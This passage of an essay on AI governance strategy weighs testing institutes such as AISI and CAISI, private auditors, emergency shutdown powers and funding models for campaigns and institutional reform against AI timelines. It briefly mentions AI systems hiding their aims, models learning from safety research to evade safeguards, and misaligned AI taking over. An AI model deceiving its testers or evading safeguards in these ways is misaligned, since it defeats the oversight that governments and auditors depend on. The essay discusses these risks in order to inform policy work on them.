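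Two parliamentary committees want a law to deal with this. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had proposed the amendment on emergency shutdowns. The Commons business committee prefers to keep AISI as a source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. That regulator could pause risky training, delay a release or suspend a service, while ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

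The Tony Blair Institute also thinks AISI should stay out of regulation. A good reason for this is that a company may show more to testers who can't punish it. But AISI would lose some of that advantage if it had to pass its findings to a separate regulator. A British regulator would also still face the objection ministers made to the shutdown amendment, that most of the dangerous models are built abroad.

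AISI shows that a government can set up a competent testing body in about a year without new legislation. Giving that body any power over companies requires a law, and campaigning for that law is direct influence and faces all the usual obstacles.

### Auditors outside the state

Governments can also get independent information by encouraging private auditors. California took this approach in SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits as an incentive to volunteer. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have made auditors join a state register from January 2027 and let the public report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires the largest developers to bring in outside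 auditors.

Whether audits like these reduce risk probably depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these firms often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. The researchers then assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

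AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators. A register can expel an auditor who lies, but a registered auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by assigning auditors at random, but few firms can yet test an advanced model. A judgment about whether an AI system is hiding its aims is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

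### The fate of Congress's technology office

Even a respected advisory body can be vulnerable. The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995, although Congress had tried to protect it from party politics. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its reports set out options without recommending one.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Legislators simply stopped funding the office and didn't need to repeal the 1972 law that created it, which is still on the books. Another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office, began a few technology assessments in 2002 but didn't set up a large team for them until 2019, so Congress went more than two decades without a proper replacement.

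The office was also slow, commonly taking a year or two to complete a major study. That was acceptable for questions about energy or missile defence, but AISI's six-day report on Mythos is closer to the pace that AI policy needs. Even a quick report isn't much use, however, if the legislature takes two years to respond.

### Preparing to regulate

In Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, the argument for narrow institutions starts from uncertainty about which rules AI will need. Strict rules written too early might fail to fit the technology or drive developers abroad, but companies left to the market have reason to underinvest in safety. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without yet deciding how. Three of their proposals would do most for a government facing something like Magma:

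- Flexible definitions would let officials change which AI systems a law covers without going back to the legislature.
- Secure channels would let employees of AI companies report dangers to the right government office without fear of retaliation.
- Government testers would learn to examine advanced models before release, under voluntary or mandatory schemes.

Flexible definitions would help when a threshold goes out of date, as the one in the EU's AI Act soon began to. But officials could also use that flexibility to loosen a definition quickly. If the threshold is written into a statute, a government that wants to exempt a favoured company at least has to do it in public.

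Winter and Bullock's strongest point is that waiting for clear evidence of danger may leave too little time to build an institution. Suppose a testing agency takes two years to build, and the evidence appears one year before a company makes a decisive choice. A government that starts building only then will have its agency a year too late, instead of having a year to use one built in advance.

The same reasoning is also a problem for their plan, because they would hold off on heavy regulation until the need for it is clear, and laws take time to pass and enforce too. If the law in this example also took two years, the prepared government would have an excellent agency that fully understood the danger but had no legal way to prevent it. Their approach works best if legislators grant some emergency powers early, which Sobel failed to get. Some of their measures would also probably burden companies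 more than they claim, since mandatory testing can delay a release.

### Many small decisions

Watney also distrusts master plans. He took his title from a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann thought a ban on dangerous technologies wouldn't work, and favored a long series of modest measures, adjusted year by year. He expected the world to need new political institutions but thought most early guesses about them would be wrong.

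AI safety already has an example of such a guess. Watney writes that two or three years ago, researchers mostly agreed that developers should train models on AI safety research so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now think they shouldn't, because the same research can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring this training would have made things worse.

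A long series of decisions is safe only if somebody can correct the mistakes. Suppose governments and companies face 20 important decisions and have a 95% chance of getting each one right. If any mistake is fatal, their chance of getting through all 20 is about 36%. If they can correct nine mistakes in ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Without correction, raising their accuracy on each decision from 95% to 97% would increase it only to about 54%.

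This is a good reason to pay for bodies that look for mistakes. Watney wants an agency to investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. He also wants a reserve of engineers with security clearances who can move quickly into government, several competing auditors, and more expert staff for Congress. New agencies often follow a shock, as NASA followed the launch of Sputnik, so he wants detailed proposals ready before the next shock.

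His position lies between Karnofsky's and Wagner's. Like Karnofsky, he chooses institutions for what they could do about AI, but he is less confident that anyone can work out beforehand which measures to build them around. He is now setting up a team to act on this view at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded under another name.

### How narrow bodies fail

Watney sees essentially no downside to a well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI. He estimates that a centre able to carry out the government's AI plan would cost about $84 million a year, close to what Britain already spends. CAISI received $10 million in 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill by Jay Obernolte would give it a permanent legal basis and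 $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

CAISI has political problems as well as financial ones. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government blocked it, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers in which the tests had little influence. CAISI's staff were doing the work that a nearcaster would want, but the decision-makers had no obligation to use it.

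AISI has fared better. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and turned its attention towards crime and national security. The new name seems to have changed less than critics might have expected. They could reasonably have feared that AISI would drop the question of whether people might lose control of AI, but the government insisted that the work wouldn't change, as Jennings-Trace reported in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI has since warned that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

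Capture would be harder for outsiders to detect, because AISI binds its staff to strict confidentiality. AISI needs the companies' goodwill to get their models and hires people who used to work for them, so it might soften a report to protect its access to the next model. It regularly finds major gaps in all the companies' models, which is some evidence that this hasn't happened.

The more basic limitation is that a narrow body can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. General reformers are only partly right to claim an advantage here. If a newly discovered danger shows up in how a model behaves, a team that already has skilled testers and access to models can switch to it within weeks, which is much faster than electing a wiser parliament.

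But testing misses some dangers. Two governments can race to deploy systems that have passed every test. A government could also use a perfectly obedient system to spy on its opponents or to stay in power, and an institute inside the Cabinet Office is badly placed to raise the alarm about its own department. Watney partly recognises this, since one reason he wants more expertise in Congress is to oversee how the president's own agencies use AI. That oversight depends on legislators being independent enough to use what the experts tell them, and a testing institute can't give them that independence.

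## How should effort be divided between the two routes?

Campaigns and institutions often depend on each other, so most funders will want to support some of each. They need to know where the next dollar or hour of work would do the most good, given what others are already doing, and knowing which route is better overall doesn't help them much with that.

### One reform and one campaign

Two projects can be compared by their expected effect on risk, divided by their cost. For each project, the expected effect is the chance of adoption, times the chance that it will then be in force when the decisive choices about AI are made, times its net effect on risk. The second chance depends on the project's lead time and durability. The table applies this method to a voting reform and a campaign for an AI law, using invented numbers.

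| Input | Voting reform | Campaign for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 15 years | 2 years |
| Half-life once in force | 50 years | 10 years |
| Chance of adoption | 30% | 10% |
| Change in the risk of catastrophe, up or down | 1 percentage point | 0.5 points |
| Chance that the change is for the better | 60% | 80% |
| Net effect | Cut of 0.2 points | Cut of 0.3 points |
| Cost | $20 million | $10 million |

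The reform's expected effect depends on both the size and the direction of the change in risk. The reform has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one point, so on average it cuts the risk by 0.2 points.

The ranking then depends on the median wait for the decisive choices:

| Median wait | Cut in risk per $100 million, reform | Cut in risk per $100 million, campaign |
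|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.02 points | 0.15 points |
| 14 years | 0.11 points | 0.11 points |
| 24 years | 0.13 points | 0.08 points |

Two people who agree on every number in the first table can therefore still disagree about which project to fund. With a median of 4 years, the campaign would be better even if the reform were certain to help. With a median of 24 years, the reform is better by about 1.6 to 1. But the campaign moves ahead if the chance that the reform helps falls from 60% to 55%, which halves the reform's net effect, or if the reform costs more than about $32 million. It easily could cost more than that if its supporters had to spend as much defending it as Alaska's did. Someone who thinks medians of 4 and 24 years are equally likely should prefer the campaign, by about 1.5 to 1.

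### Diminishing returns

These figures assume that a second $20 million would achieve as much as the first. Usually it wouldn't, because people tend to fund the most promising cities and the most receptive lawmakers first. A funder can use a simple model of diminishing returns to work out how much to spend on one route before switching to the other.

Let x be the share of a fixed budget that goes to reform, so that 1 − x goes to direct influence, and suppose the total value is:

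a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x)

The weights a and b reflect how much each route can achieve. The natural logarithm, ln, means that every doubling of spending on a route adds the same amount of value, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. A little more money for reform adds value at a rate of a/x, and a little more for influence adds it at a rate of b/(1 − x). If one rate is higher, moving money towards that route helps. The best split makes them equal:

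a/x = b/(1 − x), so x = a/(a + b)

If reform has a weight of 1 and direct influence a weight of 3, reform should get a quarter of the budget. If the budget were split evenly, the next dollar would do three times as much good spent on direct influence as on reform.

Nobody knows the right split, but a moderate error wastes much less than nearly neglecting a worthwhile route. If reform should get a quarter of the budget, giving it half wastes the equivalent of about 12% of the whole budget, and giving it a tenth wastes about 9%. Giving it only 1% wastes about 45%.

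This result depends partly on the formula, because the logarithm makes a share of zero infinitely bad for any route with a positive weight. A reform that does as much harm as good would have a weight of zero and should get no share. The logarithm also doesn't allow for returns that rise before they fall. Returns can do this, as they did when ControlAI recruited parliamentarians, or when a referendum campaign achieves nothing until it has all the signatures it needs.

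### When to put everything into one route

The best split applies to everyone's combined spending, so a small donor can do more good by not dividing her own giving in the same ratio. Suppose other people spend $10 million on reform and $90 million on direct influence, and the weights are again 1 and 3. Total spending should then be 25% reform and 75% direct influence, so a donor with $1 million should give all of it to reform. Funding both would make sense only after reform had received another $20 million. If others instead spent $40 million on reform and $60 million on direct influence, she should give everything to direct influence.

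Another reason not to divide effort between the two routes is that some projects only work above a minimum size. A donor with $3 million might be able to win approval voting in one city or keep an office in Washington open for a few years. If she splits the money evenly, each project gets half of what it needs and both may fail.

People who give their time have even more reason to specialise, because skills are harder to divide than money. Suppose Ana, a former minister, could do 6 units of good a year as a lobbyist or 3 designing institutions, while Ben could do 2 in either job. If the movement needs one person in each job, Ana should lobby and Ben should design, even though Ana is better at both. Together they would do 8 units a year, compared with 5 if they swapped. Because of this effect, which economists call comparative advantage, advice to work on the "best" route can be wrong for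 most people who hear it.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work to do early. His main reason for waiting was that people see distant threats less clearly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway.

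He gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work early:

- Course setting: if a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more by turning sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them early, provided they last and need little upkeep.
- Growth: an hour spent building a movement might lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some work has stages that have to follow one another, as each storey of a skyscraper rests on the one below.

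Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

The two routes don't correspond to early and late work. Ord counts political influence as a general-purpose resource, because a legislator who trusts a campaigner can help with whichever law turns out to matter. A campaign for one clause is specific work and can go out of date, as the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act soon began to. Improving an institution is a kind of self-improvement for a whole society, but Alaska's voting system hasn't met the condition about upkeep. Reform also has more serial depth than most campaigns, because states are unlikely to copy a city's voting system before the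 city has used it, and extra money can't bring the next election forward. Ord was least certain about how much serial depth matters.

### The case for preparing for early AI

Ord later added another reason to do specific work early, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person's contribution makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years.

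He assumed, as in the portfolio model above, that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done. An extra unit of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that receives a tenth as much work in total. His colleagues' median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that preparations for late AI would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable.

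In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, preparing for late AI came out about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He had only five to eight guesses for each input, and swapping one person's guesses for another's could reverse the result.

The early period in his model ended in 2035, and forecasters now think AI is much more likely to arrive by then than his colleagues thought. If the two periods were equally likely and the other guesses still held, preparing for early AI would be favored in both models, by 15 to 1 in one and 3 to 1 in the other. But many more people are preparing for early AI now than in 2015, so adding another person is less valuable.

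### The case for slower work

Ord now suspects that specialists in AI risk have moved from hedging against early AI to planning as if it will happen. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks governments do far too little to prepare for the early end of such a range, but that people already working on the problem may neglect the late end.

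Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Other slow projects can grow enough to make up for a loss of that size. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for how soon transformative AI might arrive.

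A reform that takes 15 years is more likely to come too late than a book that takes five. On Ord's median, the reform would probably arrive too late, and he gave that median before the much shorter forecasts of November. His better argument for reform is that the world will look very different if AI comes late. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, and other companies may lead the industry. Campaigners who spent years befriending today's officials may have to start again, whereas a well-designed institution should be useful to whoever is in office.

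Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045) and argues that which one a person should prepare for depends on what they have to offer. Experts who can start work today can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by preparing for the earliest date, when few others will be ready. Funders have more reason to prepare for 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Effective altruists' resources have also grown by 10–25% a year, and nine more years of that growth would make them 2.4 to 7.5 times as large.

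Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. The two researchers estimated that the future would be 29% and 54% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On these figures, preparing for 2027 is better only if it reduces the risk of takeover by at least 29% or 54% more than preparing for 2035 would. The researchers admit that they might easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

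This suggests that experienced campaigners should concentrate on the next few years while large funders pay for slower work. But 2035 is only nine years away, so a new agency or a permanent citizens' assembly suits that date better than a voting reform that takes 15 years. Forethought tentatively recommends preparing for dates like 2045 only in work on other problems, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason better. Very slow reforms fit best in that work.

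Ord wants people to specialise in different timelines, according to Wiblin's (2026) summary of an interview with him. One person may reasonably devote a whole career to the possibility that AI arrives in two years, but it would be a mistake to treat that date as certain and have everyone else plan for it too.

### How quickly to spend

A fund that spends quickly will have little left if AI comes late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the actual rate was at most 3%. But in the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is at most 5% even if AI comes soon.

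The difference matters a great deal to reformers because a fund that spent 35% of its capital each year and earned no interest would have about 12% left after five years, when a 15-year reform would be only a third of the way through. Cook and Corlouer also allow for a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which a funder would want to spend everything it had left. Campaigners could use a sudden increase in funding to press for emergency powers, but voting reformers could do almost nothing with it.

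### Cheap pilots

A pilot can be worth funding even if the reform it tests looks like a bad bet. Suppose a donor has $21 million, and each $1 million spent on a campaign does one unit of good. A $20 million reform has a 30% chance of doing 50 units of good and a 70% chance of doing none, so it would do 15 units on average. Spending the full $21 million on the campaign would do 21 units.

Now suppose a $1 million pilot would show whether the reform works. If it does, the donor funds the reform and gets 50 units. If it doesn't, she gives her remaining $20 million to the campaign and gets 20. The average is 29 units, so paying for the pilot is better than giving everything to the campaign.

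But a pilot takes time. If this one takes three years and the median wait for the decisive choices is four years, there is a 41% chance that the choices come before she has spent the rest of her money. The pilot plan is then worth only about 17 units, so she should campaign straight away. If the median wait is 24 years, the plan is worth about 27 units, and she should run the pilot. The plan would also be worth about 27 units with a median wait of only four years if the pilot took six months.

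A pilot's speed matters as much as its price. A citizens' assembly on AI can meet for a few weekends, whereas a charter city that needs decades to produce results is too slow. The pilot's results also have to be accurate, which is hard to ensure for a prediction market that officials aren't yet using.

Founders Pledge came to a similar view after its research on institutional reform. It preferred research and building credibility to policy experiments, which it considered riskier, and suggested working in small, well-run countries where mistakes would do less damage and other governments might copy the successes. It favours reforms that work quickly if catastrophe is urgent, and learning more and making broad improvements if the risk is low and persistent. It also considered better-informed policy well worth a few years' delay. That is reasonable with a median of 24 years but looks hard to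 justify with a median of 4.

### Where funders have put their money

Effective altruist funders have given modest sums to voting reform. Will MacAskill, who co-wrote *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, investigated a $628,600 grant from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. The foundation Good Ventures lists a second grant to the Center of $1.8 million over three years. Open Philanthropy considered voting reform neglected and hoped it would improve policy by reducing extreme partisanship and bringing in more qualified candidates. It also recommended $217,000 for a ranked-choice campaign, according to *FairVote Washington ranked choice voting adoption*. By August 2022 the Center had also received $300,000 from the Future Fund and over $40,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the article *Center for Election Science*.

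These grants come to about $3 million over several years, roughly a twentieth of what Public First spent on the 2026 elections. But voting reform also gets money from other donors, which reduces how much each additional dollar achieves. Alaskans defending their voting system raised about eight times as much as all these grants together. A donor who looked only at effective altruists' grants would think voting reform more neglected than it is, and would overestimate how much difference her own grant could make.

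The Effective Institutions Project now spends most of its resources on AI. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* reports that the group says AI has been a core focus since its founding in 2021. It brings AI companies and safety researchers together, advises donors, and commissions reports on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond better to AI. The reports are closer to narrow reform than to lobbying. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work* records a $400,000 grant over two years. The group also still works on general reform. The Packard Foundation gave it $300,000 across 2024 and 2025, half of it for a project called Revitalizing American Governance.

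Michael Dickens argues for direct influence in a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, though the views are his own. Like Segerie, he wants more advocacy relative to research. By a quick estimate, work on getting companies and governments to act on safety research receives less than a tenth as much money as the research itself. Ideally, people would study AI policy for 10 or 20 years and then campaign for whatever experts agreed on, but he thinks that would probably be too late. He ranks talking to policymakers and drafting legislation highest among the projects he considered for preventing an AI catastrophe.

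He thinks the risk that advocacy will backfire is worth accepting, since nobody can pass a law without advocating for it. He is less worried than many people about passing imperfect laws, because legislators can strengthen them later, as they did with early environmental protections. He admits that he has no background in policy and spent only three months on the review.

Dickens compares advocacy with research, so his figures can't show that advocacy is more neglected than institutional reform. He also wrote before AI groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but that money may not have reached the projects he favours. ControlAI's campaign in Congress is still tiny, and hiring another adviser for it would cost far less than Public First spent on Alex Bores's unsuccessful primary campaign.
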